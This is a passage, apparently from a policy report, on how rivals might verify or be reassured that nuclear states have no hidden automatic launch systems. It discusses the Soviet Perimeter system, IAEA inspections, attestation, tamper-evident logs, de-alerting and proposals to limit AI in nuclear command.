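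This worked differently for different missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the American Peacekeeper and Trident missiles would hold no target data. The older Minuteman III's guidance computer needed a target to stay aligned, so the Air Force gave it points in the open ocean.

When reporters asked about verifying the pledge at a press conference in Moscow on the day of the announcement, a senior administration official said there would be no verification measures (The White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1994). Crews could restore the targets "within a matter of minutes". Asked whether Russia had objected to verification, the official said that "the issue didn't really come up". The two militaries had, however, told each other in detail how they would carry out the change.

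Inspections would have achieved little anyway. A missile with a target in its memory looks the same from outside as one without, and a crew could have entered a new target soon after the inspectors left. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that critics saw no military significance in the agreement for these reasons. Defenders of the agreement said that it symbolised better relations and that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit anything important. Blair disputed the second claim, saying that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically revert to their old targets.

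A promise to keep an automatic launch system switched off would be easy to reverse and hard to check. A promise not to build one would be a little better, since building a system takes longer than switching one on. But a state that already had the sensors, communication links and rockets for other purposes might only need to connect them.

### How inspectors look for what a state has not declared

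The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the closest thing to a working system for proving that something hidden doesn't exist. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them. For its first decades, the agency mostly measured nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under this system without the agency noticing. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

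According to Baker, the rules had such a large gap because negotiators seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most countries couldn't build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that no government would let inspectors wander around its territory. After Iraq, many states agreed to stronger rules called Additional Protocols. These let the agency visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to pick up particles of uranium or plutonium.

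The agency now starts by looking for signs of a secret site in satellite images, trade records, the state's own declarations and, above all, tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker thinks nothing could replace. It then asks the state to explain, or sends inspectors. No single sign has to be decisive. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building that the agency later judged was very likely a secret reactor. A false declaration can be useful because it gives investigators a detailed story to compare with other records.

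Even so, the agency often can't reach a conclusion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the stronger rules. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret fuel plant under those rules. That is encouraging, but Baker also found very few attempts, so the rules have not been tested much.

Some of the IAEA's methods would carry over to launch systems. Intelligence agencies could pool tips, compare declarations with purchases and ask awkward questions. But an automatic launch system would be harder to detect than uranium or plutonium, which are rare, give off radiation and leave particles behind when handled. Connecting a seismic sensor to a transmitter leaves no such particles. The IAEA also mostly inspects states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, whereas an inspector looking for an automatic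 launch system would have to enter the most secret parts of nuclear-armed states.

### Two Soviet secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned making biological weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet government then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many for Biopreparat, an organisation that officially produced vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

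Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left suspicious, but their hosts went on denying everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

A laboratory can use the same fermenters for vaccines and weapons, much as a military can use the same radio link for a president's order and a machine's. A programme employing tens of thousands of people stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years, and a launch trigger that a few engineers could build would be easier to hide. However, the case is stronger evidence of what intelligence agencies miss on their own than of what inspections would miss, because there were no inspections until the defector had told the agencies where to look.

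Perimeter was a smaller secret, and foreign governments apparently missed it. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test flights of part of the system, which looked like a routine exercise. Hoffman told ABC News that the scary part was that "they built it and nobody knew". American agencies may have known more than they have admitted, but the public learned of the system only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

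People took risks to disclose Perimeter. Yarynich worried that speaking openly put him in danger, and Thompson wrote that a Russian official who had talked to Americans about the system died after a mysterious fall down a flight of stairs. Their disclosures also didn't let outsiders follow what happened next. Even two of the best-informed outsiders, who had both written about the system, disagreed about whether Russia was dismantling it. In 2009, Hoffman told ABC News there were signs Russia had begun to shut down parts of it, while Blair said its status was essentially unchanged.

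### After New START

Any new inspections would have to start almost from nothing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a stalemate in which Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a time and Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started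 ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, says Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement does not commit any of them to inspections.

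The two countries can still watch each other with satellites, radars, intercepted signals and spies. They relied on satellites to verify the first arms agreements of the 1970s, after the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage.

New START would not have exposed an automatic launch system even when it worked well. Its inspectors went only to declared sites, where they mostly counted and measured missiles, bombers and warheads. They had no right to ask what would cause a missile to launch. However, the United States and Russia have lost a group of officers who knew how to host a rival's inspectors at a nuclear base without revealing too much. Any attempt to inspect command systems would need people with that experience.

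### What such a system might leave to be seen

Without inspections, a rival would have to look for physical traces and for people willing to talk.

| Possible sign | How outsiders might find it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets and their tests | Radar and satellites track the flight; receivers pick up the broadcast | A backup way to send orders that people give, like the American relay rockets |
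| Sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Purchases, construction or leaked plans | Monitoring earthquakes and foreign nuclear tests, or assessing war damage |
| Dedicated links and buried antennas | Satellite images of digging; test transmissions | Ordinary backup communications |
| Duty crews | Housing, shift changes and training messages | Any underground command post |
| Insiders who talk | Defections, interviews and memoirs | Mistakes, exaggeration or a planted story |

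Each sign has an innocent explanation, but together they would be more suspicious than any one alone. A state might have relay rockets for good reasons, but if it also built explosion sensors linked directly to the rockets' base, a rival would have good grounds to ask what the links were for.

Flight tests are the easiest sign of a hidden automatic launch system to detect, but one of the least informative. START I generally prohibited each side from encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during tests, so that the other side could record the data. These data show how a missile performs, but not whether a person or an automatic system launched it. Engineers can also change the trigger on a working rocket without another flight test.

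A rival probably could not see the position of the switch, the crew's written instructions, or the rule that connects the sensors to the launch order. Engineers could test the whole chain indoors with simulated signals and a disconnected transmitter.

A fully automatic system would be more dangerous than Perimeter and might also be easier to hide, because it would have no officers on duty in a bunker who could later defect or give interviews. It would still need designers, technicians and someone to approve it. Outsiders know about the rejected Soviet version only because a few such people talked.

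### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden automatic launch system. Inspectors visit and find nothing. How much this should reassure the government depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a system if one existed.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states in the rival's position have a hidden system, and that inspectors never report a system where none exists.

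| Chance of catching a hidden system | Systems found | Systems missed | Suspicion after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 10 of 910, or about 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 of 950, or about 5% |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 95 of 995, or about 9.5% |

If *p* is the estimated probability that a hidden system exists and *d* is the chance that an inspection would detect it if it did, the probability after a clean inspection is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). Starting from a probability of 10%, a clean inspection with a 50% chance of detection lowers it to about 5%, but one with a 5% chance lowers it only to about 9.5%, even if the hosts are cooperative.

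Many weak inspections can make up for one strong one only if each has an independent chance of finding the system. In that case, fourteen inspections, each with a 5% chance of success, would together lower the suspicion to about 5%. But if the state keeps the system somewhere inspectors never go, all fourteen will miss it. Suppose that only one in five hidden systems would be at a site open to inspectors. Even if inspectors eventually found every one of those, 80 of the original 100 would remain hidden, and the suspicion would never fall below 80 in 980, or about 8%.

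Real inspectors would also raise false alarms, because relay rockets and explosion sensors have innocent uses. If they flagged half of 100 guilty states and a tenth of 900 innocent ones, only 50 of the 140 flagged states, or about 36%, would have a hidden system. A flagged state's rival would become much more afraid of it, and that fear would be mistaken about two times in three. A government without such a system might therefore refuse an inspection even if it had no secrets to protect.

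The most useful inspections would be likely to find a hidden launch system wherever it was, and unlikely to mistake ordinary communications for one. Each available method does badly on at least one of these criteria.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. American and Soviet, later Russian, officials did this under arms treaties from 1987 on. They escorted the inspectors, checked their instruments and put soft covers over warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape.

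Inspectors can also use a well-chosen measurement to check one fact without learning the rest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, when a 1987 treaty had banned only one of them. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by detecting their neutrons, without opening them.

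Managed access to a command post could show that a certain room contains desks for people, or that a certain cabinet has no cable running to the transmitter. It would also reveal the post's location, layout and some of its routine. Hosts could cover screens and remove documents, but the more they hid, the less the visit would prove. Visiting one room would provide no evidence about any other. Soviet biologists gave visitors a kind of managed access in 1991 and used it to go on denying the programme.

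Inspectors can count the neutrons a missile emits, but a launch rule emits nothing they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz make this point about AI in general. Arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and no comparable measurement exists for what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to work out what trained models compute internally, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

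### Inspecting the interface between sensors and launch orders

Inspectors could examine only the point in the network where a warning would have to become an order. In a system under human control, the warning equipment should not be connected to the equipment that issues orders. Sensor data should end at a screen, where a person reads them, and someone should compose the order on separate equipment. Inspectors could trace the cables on both sides to confirm that nothing connects the two, and could feed in a simulated attack to see whether an order came out.

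This is probably the most informative of the methods, because it works equally well for trained models and relay circuits. It would show that sensors at one site, on one day, could not produce a launch order without a person. It would also reveal the part of the network that an enemy would most like to know about, because a rival that knew exactly which officers and machines stood between a warning and an order would know whom to kill and what to imitate.

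A state could get around a test of the interface by building a second, secret path from other sensors to another transmitter. A simulated attack might also fail to trigger a system that the state had switched off for the day. Nor can the test detect a person who acts as part of the machine. If an officer had orders to send the launch message whenever a light came on, the inspectors would see a human between the sensors and the transmitter, even though the officer made no decision.

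Inspectors could instead start with the weapons, which are easier to count than secret circuits. If every launcher needed two people to turn keys, no machine could fire it alone. Satellites could help to confirm the number of silos, and inspectors could choose some at random to check. Confirming that launchers need people would be useful, because Perimeter's rockets could launch missiles without any action by the missiles' crews. But crews at ordinary silos turn their keys when they receive a valid order, and they cannot tell whether a president or a computer composed it, so inspecting launchers would not rule out a computer that gives the order. Mobile launchers and submarines would be much harder to sample, because their safety depends on keeping their locations secret.

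### Software attestation

Attestation lets a computer prove which program it is running. A protected chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a secret key. A verifier compares this hash with the hash of a program that both sides have approved.

If the chip reports accurately, this proves that a particular computer was running a particular program at the time. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the program. But somebody must have read the approved program to know that it cannot order a launch, and reading it exposes its flaws. The two sides might limit this exposure by jointly writing a very small program for the critical step, such as refusing to pass on any order that lacks a person's code, and leaving everything else uninspected.

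It would also be hard to find a chip that both sides trust, because a nuclear power would not want a rival's chip in its command network, and the rival would not trust one that the host had made and could have altered. Arms inspectors have dealt with a milder form of this problem by letting both sides test their instruments, but a chip has far more places to hide a change than a tape measure or a neutron detector.

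Attestation also covers only the computers that take part. A second computer in another bunker would never send its fingerprint, and a fixed-rule trigger made of relays would have no software to fingerprint. Much old command equipment may also lack the chips that attestation needs.

### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so if somebody later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. A state could log every order that passed through its command network, along with proof that a person had authorised it. It could give a rival only the latest fingerprint each day. Inspectors could later ask to see a few entries and check that they belonged to the original record.

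Such a log could show that a person had approved every order in past exercises. The daily fingerprint would reveal very little, but even a few log entries might reveal how often the state practises, how long its officers take and which units respond.

Logs work best for activities that happen often. Baker suggests logs of chip activity as one way to check how companies train large AI models, because training keeps many chips busy for a long time. An automatic launch system, however, may do nothing for forty years, and its log would be as blank as that of a state with no such system. The first entry showing a launch without a human decision would come too late to prevent the launch, and a hidden system would not write to the shared log anyway.

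A physical seal might work better than a log for a system that a state admitted to having. The IAEA seals containers of nuclear material and points cameras at them, so that inspectors don't have to recount the contents if the seal is intact. Inspectors could similarly seal Perimeter's switch in the off position, and a remote signal that the seal had broken would warn the other side that Russia had activated the system. But a Russian leader might not want to send that warning during a crisis, and the seal would not show whether Russia had another switch that inspectors had never seen.

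### Lin's judgement and the case against it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not the inside of buildings where people develop AI. On-site inspections would help little, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is actually running, and a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. Lin therefore thinks states should limit the risky uses of AI in their own forces rather than rely on such agreements.

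Attestation addresses part of this argument, since it can show which code is running on a computer inspectors know about, but it does not help with disguised code or with computers they don't know about. Lin's conclusion is hard to dispute when applied to whether a state has kept AI out of its command network.

The best argument against applying his conclusion to a hidden launch system is that AI software can run on almost any computer, while a launch system needs more than a computer. A system for retaliating after the leaders are dead has to detect nuclear explosions, survive them, obtain valid launch codes and reach missiles across a continent. That takes hardened sites, radio links and the cooperation of whoever controls the codes. All of these are easier to find than software, and some involve many people who might talk.

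Lin also has in mind verification that gives high confidence, but a lower standard can still be useful. The IAEA makes building a secret plant riskier and gives other governments some warning, even though it doesn't prove that a country has no such plant. If an inspection had even a 50% chance of exposing a hidden launch system, a leader would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of keeping the system secret.

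Governments have also changed their minds about what they will let others inspect. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s but accepted them in the 1987 treaty. Baker finds that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones, and argues that with enough preparation, states could also verify rules on training large AI models. His argument about AI doesn't apply to a dead hand, which might need none of the thousands of specialised chips that such training requires. Still, the history suggests that governments' current refusal to show any part of their command networks need not be permanent.

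This argument is strongest when a state would have to build the system from scratch. It is much weaker when a state, such as Russia, already has the rockets, sensors and bunkers and would only have to bypass the officers. Lin's reasoning then applies almost unchanged, even without AI, because a satellite or a visitor would see the same things before and after the change.

Better evidence would probably require cooperation from a government that wanted to be believed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, then gave them up and helped the IAEA reconstruct what it had done. According to Baker, the agency learned from this what it takes to verify that a country has no undeclared facilities left. South Africa could be open because it no longer had an arsenal to protect. A state that intends to keep its nuclear weapons would have to open its records while still depending on the command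 network they describe.

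## What could reassure a rival without proof?

A government that cannot prove it has no hidden automatic launch system can still make its denial more believable, or make such a system less likely and less dangerous. Three questions help to judge whether a proposal would do any of this:

- Would the measure cost a state more if it were lying than if it were telling the truth?
- Would it weaken anybody's reasons for automating a launch?
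- Would it limit the harm if a hidden system existed anyway?

States will also ask how much they would have to reveal, since an enemy could use almost any detail of a command network.

A promise is weak evidence when lying carries little penalty. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 states have a hidden system, and that a rival asks each state to promise in writing that it has none. All 900 honest states sign, and so do 90 of the others, because signing a false promise carries almost no penalty. Among the states that signed, 90 in 990, or about 9%, have a hidden system, barely lower than the original 10%.

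Now suppose the rival asks for something that would make a hidden system much less useful, such as locking most missiles so that no remote signal could launch them. Perhaps 540 of the honest states agree, but only 20 of the states with hidden systems do. The chance that a state has a hidden system then falls to 20 in 560, or under 4%, if it agrees, and rises to 80 in 440, or about 18%, if it refuses. A state that refuses is still probably honest, because honest states have their own reasons for keeping missiles ready.

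Game theorists call statements that require no sacrifice *cheap talk*, and actions that are harder for a liar than for an honest state *costly signals*. An expensive action is not necessarily a costly signal. A satellite for a new hotline might cost a billion dollars, but it would cost honest and dishonest states the same, so a rival could learn nothing about a state's honesty from the purchase.

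### Declarations with fewer gaps

Existing promises of human control don't specify when a person must act, so a leader could claim to have made the decision by switching on a machine in advance. A better declaration would list the functions that stay with people and state that a person must authorise every nuclear launch at the time of launch. It would also state that activating a system beforehand does not count as authorisation, and that the rule applies to any technology.

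If Yarynich was right that officers in Perimeter's bunker decide whether to launch after an attack, Russia could sign this without changing anything. A refusal would be slightly suspicious, though Russia might refuse only because it dislikes other countries' definitions.

Lauren Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declare that a human would always give final confirmation before a launch. She argued that this had been standard practice for decades, so putting it in writing would not require concessions to an adversary. The declaration would therefore be easy to sign, but it would offer a rival little reassurance. If Singer is right in AI Frontiers that no leader would ever delegate the decision, signing it would not change what any state does.

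Precise wording makes a false declaration slightly riskier. If an engineer leaked the existence of an automatic system, the breach would be clear, whereas under a vaguer promise the government could argue that the system was allowed. Officers who objected to building or running such a system could also cite the rule. A declaration reveals almost nothing about the command network, but it doesn't limit the harm from a system that already exists.

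It would also leave out much of what worries specialists about AI. In a September speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that has no authority over the weapons but shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. He hoped that Trump and Xi would start turning the 2024 understanding into concrete measures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, likewise presents the task as turning a broad principle into operational safeguards.

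The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A government could add these safeguards to its declaration without describing its software, though a rival could not tell whether officers followed them.

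### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of how its nuclear forces could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says such reviews should be comprehensive, independent and periodic. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to check whether somebody could corrupt the data or the AI's output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

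A review is useful even if nobody abroad believes its findings. If Russian reviewers find a fault that could cause a false warning and Russia fixes it, Americans are safer whether or not they hear about it. Reviewers might also find that nobody has tested an old launch trigger for years, or that a software update has connected two systems that engineers meant to keep apart.

A review is much weaker as a signal to a rival. The state chooses the reviewers and decides what they can see, so it could keep them away from a secret system. Publishing a summary would help a little. The government could name the reviewers, list the functions they examined, and report how many problems they found and fixed and whether they found any path from a sensor to a launch order that bypassed a person. It could do this without revealing where the equipment was or how it worked. Publishing a false summary would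 carry some risk, because every independent reviewer with access would be another person who might reveal the truth.

Su and colleagues cite a 2022 American review and suggest that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate could develop a common way of assessing AI risks. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) goes further, calling for independent audits and for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. In a July speech in Italy, he proposed that states report to a standing group of government experts and keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. An outside audit of that separation would be far more convincing than a state's own summary, but it would require the kind of access to command networks that governments refuse to give.

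### Measures that build confidence

A confidence-building measure lowers suspicion without proving that a state is keeping its word. In a study for the US State Department, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, sort possible measures for AI and nuclear command into four groups:

- promises to renounce or limit AI in certain military systems
- shared standards for safe and responsible AI
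- hotlines and other ways to communicate in a crisis
- training for officials and exchanges of good practice

They also rank measures by how much effort and international collaboration each requires. For limits on military AI, a public statement by one official is at the low end, such as Shanahan saying that the United States would not have a dead hand with AI. National declarations, bilateral agreements and UN working groups are in the middle, and a multilateral agreement among nuclear-armed states is at the high end.

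The scale is useful for planning, since governments could start at the low end and work up. But it doesn't measure how much a rival should be reassured. A treaty takes years of effort, yet a state with a hidden machine could sign it as easily as an honest one. A quiet agreement between two governments not to interfere with each other's command satellites would score lower on collaboration but might do more to prevent a war.

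Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop crisis exercise with officials and technical experts. Some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in development, a claim the adversary could not have checked. Wehsener and colleagues warn that sharing too much about test procedures could help rivals improve their own systems. The technical experts thought states could agree on common standards and benchmarks without disclosing sensitive methods.

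Hotlines are the oldest measure of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a link for incidents in cyberspace. Su and colleagues suggest similar links for incidents involving AI, perhaps including one between India and Pakistan. A leader could use a hotline to explain that a single nuclear explosion was an accident. That would help if someone on the other side could still switch off its retaliatory system, but not if the system were a true doomsday machine.

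Research on which safeguards would work best is at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The network runs the project with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley. They plan to list specific safeguards, test them in exercises based on the American system, and then ask experts whether the safeguards would suit other nuclear powers.

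### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that the United States and China agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. Each country would choose its own procedures for staying below that limit.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators used to prescribe safety features without working out how likely each accident was. After 1975 they began to map the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large accidental release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates this approach with a requirement that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, which lets the manufacturer use either a ripcord or an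 automatic device.

For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest starting with an event such as an AI system inventing a threat, and then estimating the chance that each safeguard fails. Their article gives no figures for this, but some invented ones show how it would work:

| Step | Illustrative rate or probability |
|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that is not happening | Twice a year |
| Backup systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 |
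| Officers fail to catch the mistake | 1 in 10 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000002 accidental launches per year, or one every 500,000 years, which is twenty times the proposed ceiling. If the officers relied on the same corrupted data as the backup systems, they might miss half of the remaining errors instead of a tenth. The risk would then be one launch every 100,000 years, or a hundred times the ceiling.

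Some of these figures can come from evidence. Warning centres keep records of false alarms, engineers can feed false data into backup systems, and commanders can run surprise drills to see how often officers notice. But no leader has ever responded to a false warning that every officer and sensor had confirmed, so the last figure would be a guess. Raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would multiply the total risk by a hundred.

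A record without accidents cannot settle the matter either, because a state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 1 in 10 million. It is easier to show that a warhead meets the American limit of one in a billion for accidental detonation, because engineers can test switches and explosives separately, thousands of times.

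Saltini and Pan admit that such methods do not handle human and organisational failures well, and that states may be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They also want to keep several layers of safeguards rather than rely on the estimate alone.

The ceiling has an advantage over promises about AI because it applies to every technology. In the example, a machine that launched as soon as the backup systems failed to correct a false report would skip the officers and the leader. The risk would be 2 × 0.01, or 2% a year, which is 200,000 times the ceiling, whether the machine was a trained model or a box of relays. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions would need a separate calculation, starting with an accidental detonation or a fault in the explosion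 sensors.

But the ceiling works badly as reassurance. A state with a hidden machine could leave it out of the calculation and announce a low number. An honest state that published its full calculation would give its enemies a list of the ways its command network might fail. Governments might be willing to share the method and keep the figures secret. That would improve each state's safety work but tell its rival little.

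### Launch notices and a centre that never opened

Test launches can cause dangerous mistakes. To reduce that risk, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 31 May 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down.

Each side can largely verify this agreement on its own, because warning satellites can see a launch whether or not it was announced. The agreement also requires each side to reveal very little. A launch notice provides no evidence about hidden machines, but it would limit the harm from a machine that launched on warning by preventing some false alarms. The agreement was separate from New START, so it did not expire with that treaty in February 2026.

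A notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews. They treated the rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Sharing launch data in real time would have been more ambitious. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together at an air base in Colorado in case the "millennium bug" in old software caused false warnings. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint warning centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would compare launch data from their warning systems.

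The centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether Russia could tax the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents during the work. Leaders who badly wanted the centre could probably have solved these problems. But the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and later planned to put defences in Europe, which Russia opposed. Attempts to revive the centre stalled as relations worsened. Officers from the two countries had already worked together in one room in Colorado, which suggests that the obstacle was political.

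Even a working centre would have had limited value in an attack. If a Russian officer asked an American colleague whether the missiles on the screen were real, the American would say no either way. The centre would have been more useful when a third country launched a rocket or when a fault made missiles appear on only one side's screens. Feeding the other side false data for years would have been risky, because the officers receiving it could compare it with their own.

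### Keeping missiles from launching at once

Lowering alert levels, or *de-alerting*, means making weapons take longer to launch. The European Leadership Network favours it because it gives leaders more time and reduces the pressure to act on a warning. Technicians could, for example, lock open the switch that must close before a silo's missile engine can ignite. Somebody would then have to drive to the silo and remove the lock before the missile could launch. With 40 teams each taking two hours per silo, preparing a force of 400 missiles would take 20 hours.

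Physically locking missiles differs from the 1994 promise to stop aiming them, which crews could reverse within minutes from their control centres. It is also one of the few measures that would work against a hidden system. Perimeter's command rockets can launch missiles by radio without any action by the missile crews, but a radio signal can't remove a physical lock. A state with a secret dead hand would therefore lose much more by accepting locks than a state without one. Inspectors could check the locks at randomly chosen silos without entering a command post.

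Critics of de-alerting worry that it could make a crisis worse. If two countries began removing locks, each would fear finishing second, because the country that finished first could strike while its rival's silos were still locked. Satellites would detect the technicians' trucks, and a leader might take them for preparations to attack. A state that relies on silos would also have to accept the risk of losing many missiles before it could fire them.

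This problem is less serious if both countries have submarines that an enemy cannot find, because finishing first gains little when the other side can still retaliate. A country without such submarines has more to fear from locking its silos, and it might also be tempted to build a dead hand. De-alerting would therefore be safest for the countries with hidden submarines, which need it least, unless they first helped the others feel secure.

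### Removing the reasons to automate

A state that expects its missiles and chain of command to survive an attack has less use for an automatic launch system. It can buy some of that security for itself with mobile command posts, backup radios and submarines. These purchases can remove its need for an automatic system whatever a rival believes, but they are poor evidence that it doesn't have one, because a buried antenna could serve either a president or a machine.

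A rival can help by threatening the command network less. For example, an enemy that did not attack the General Staff's communication lines would keep Russian leaders in charge and leave unmet one of Perimeter's conditions for passing launch authority to the bunker. Such restraint could weaken the motive for automation and limit the harm from a machine that already existed.

Restraint is a disadvantage in a conventional war because some satellites and radio links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that promised not to attack them would leave them available to help the enemy's ordinary troops. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional networks further. A promise not to hack nuclear command systems would also be hard to check, although a state that found foreign code in its network would know that somebody had broken the promise.

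Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. In 2025, for example, President Trump announced a large expansion of American missile defences called the Golden Dome. A country that feared an American first strike might conclude that the Golden Dome could stop the few missiles that survived it. That would give the country more reason to fire early or automate retaliation, even if the United States intended only to defend itself.

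### Treaty proposals

The most prominent recent call for a treaty came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) reports that a laureates' group and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated the meeting, which the Vatican hosted. More than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The Vatican meeting followed a smaller one in Chicago, where the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) brought together about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts.

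On 16 July 2026 the participants issued the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. They also asked nuclear states to conduct fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against command networks.

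The word "reckless" is vague. It would let governments keep AI that helps catch false alarms, which avoids one objection to a complete ban. The New Paradigms Forum article, for example, argues that AI might help a president weigh options more carefully in a nuclear crisis. But every government would consider its own use of AI responsible, so negotiators would need a list of forbidden uses. The proposed treaty would also not cover a dead hand built from relays rather than AI. Elsewhere, the declaration rejects letting any "automated system" make the final launch decision, but that principle is separate from its call for a treaty.

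Su and colleagues discuss a narrower ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as drones that could carry a warhead and choose their own route or target. They say the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise describe a nuclear drone as a conventional one. In 2022, Lauren Kahn similarly proposed that nuclear states not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. She noted that the US Air Force already planned to have a person fly its B-21 bomber whenever it carried nuclear weapons.

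Inspectors could check such a ban more easily than a rule about launch software, because drones and their bases are physical objects. Negotiators would still have to define "autonomous" in a way that covered an underwater drone but not a cruise missile. Russia might have to give up Poseidon, and armed forces would resist restrictions on conventional drones. Su and colleagues expect states to resist broad bans that might deprive them of a strategic advantage. They suggest rules of behaviour instead, modelled on a 1972 agreement to prevent incidents at sea.

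A ban on autonomous delivery systems would also fail to cover an automatic system that launched ordinary missiles, such as Surikov's design, though it would rule out a future danger.

Few of these writers expect a treaty soon. In 2022, Kahn thought the prospects were poor, and Perry World House doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work for three. But it disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last, noting that militaries take years to absorb new technology. The European Leadership Network proposes starting with voluntary exchanges about human control and notices of exercises that involve autonomous systems, which could make a treaty easier to reach later.

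### Why sceptics expect little from reassurance

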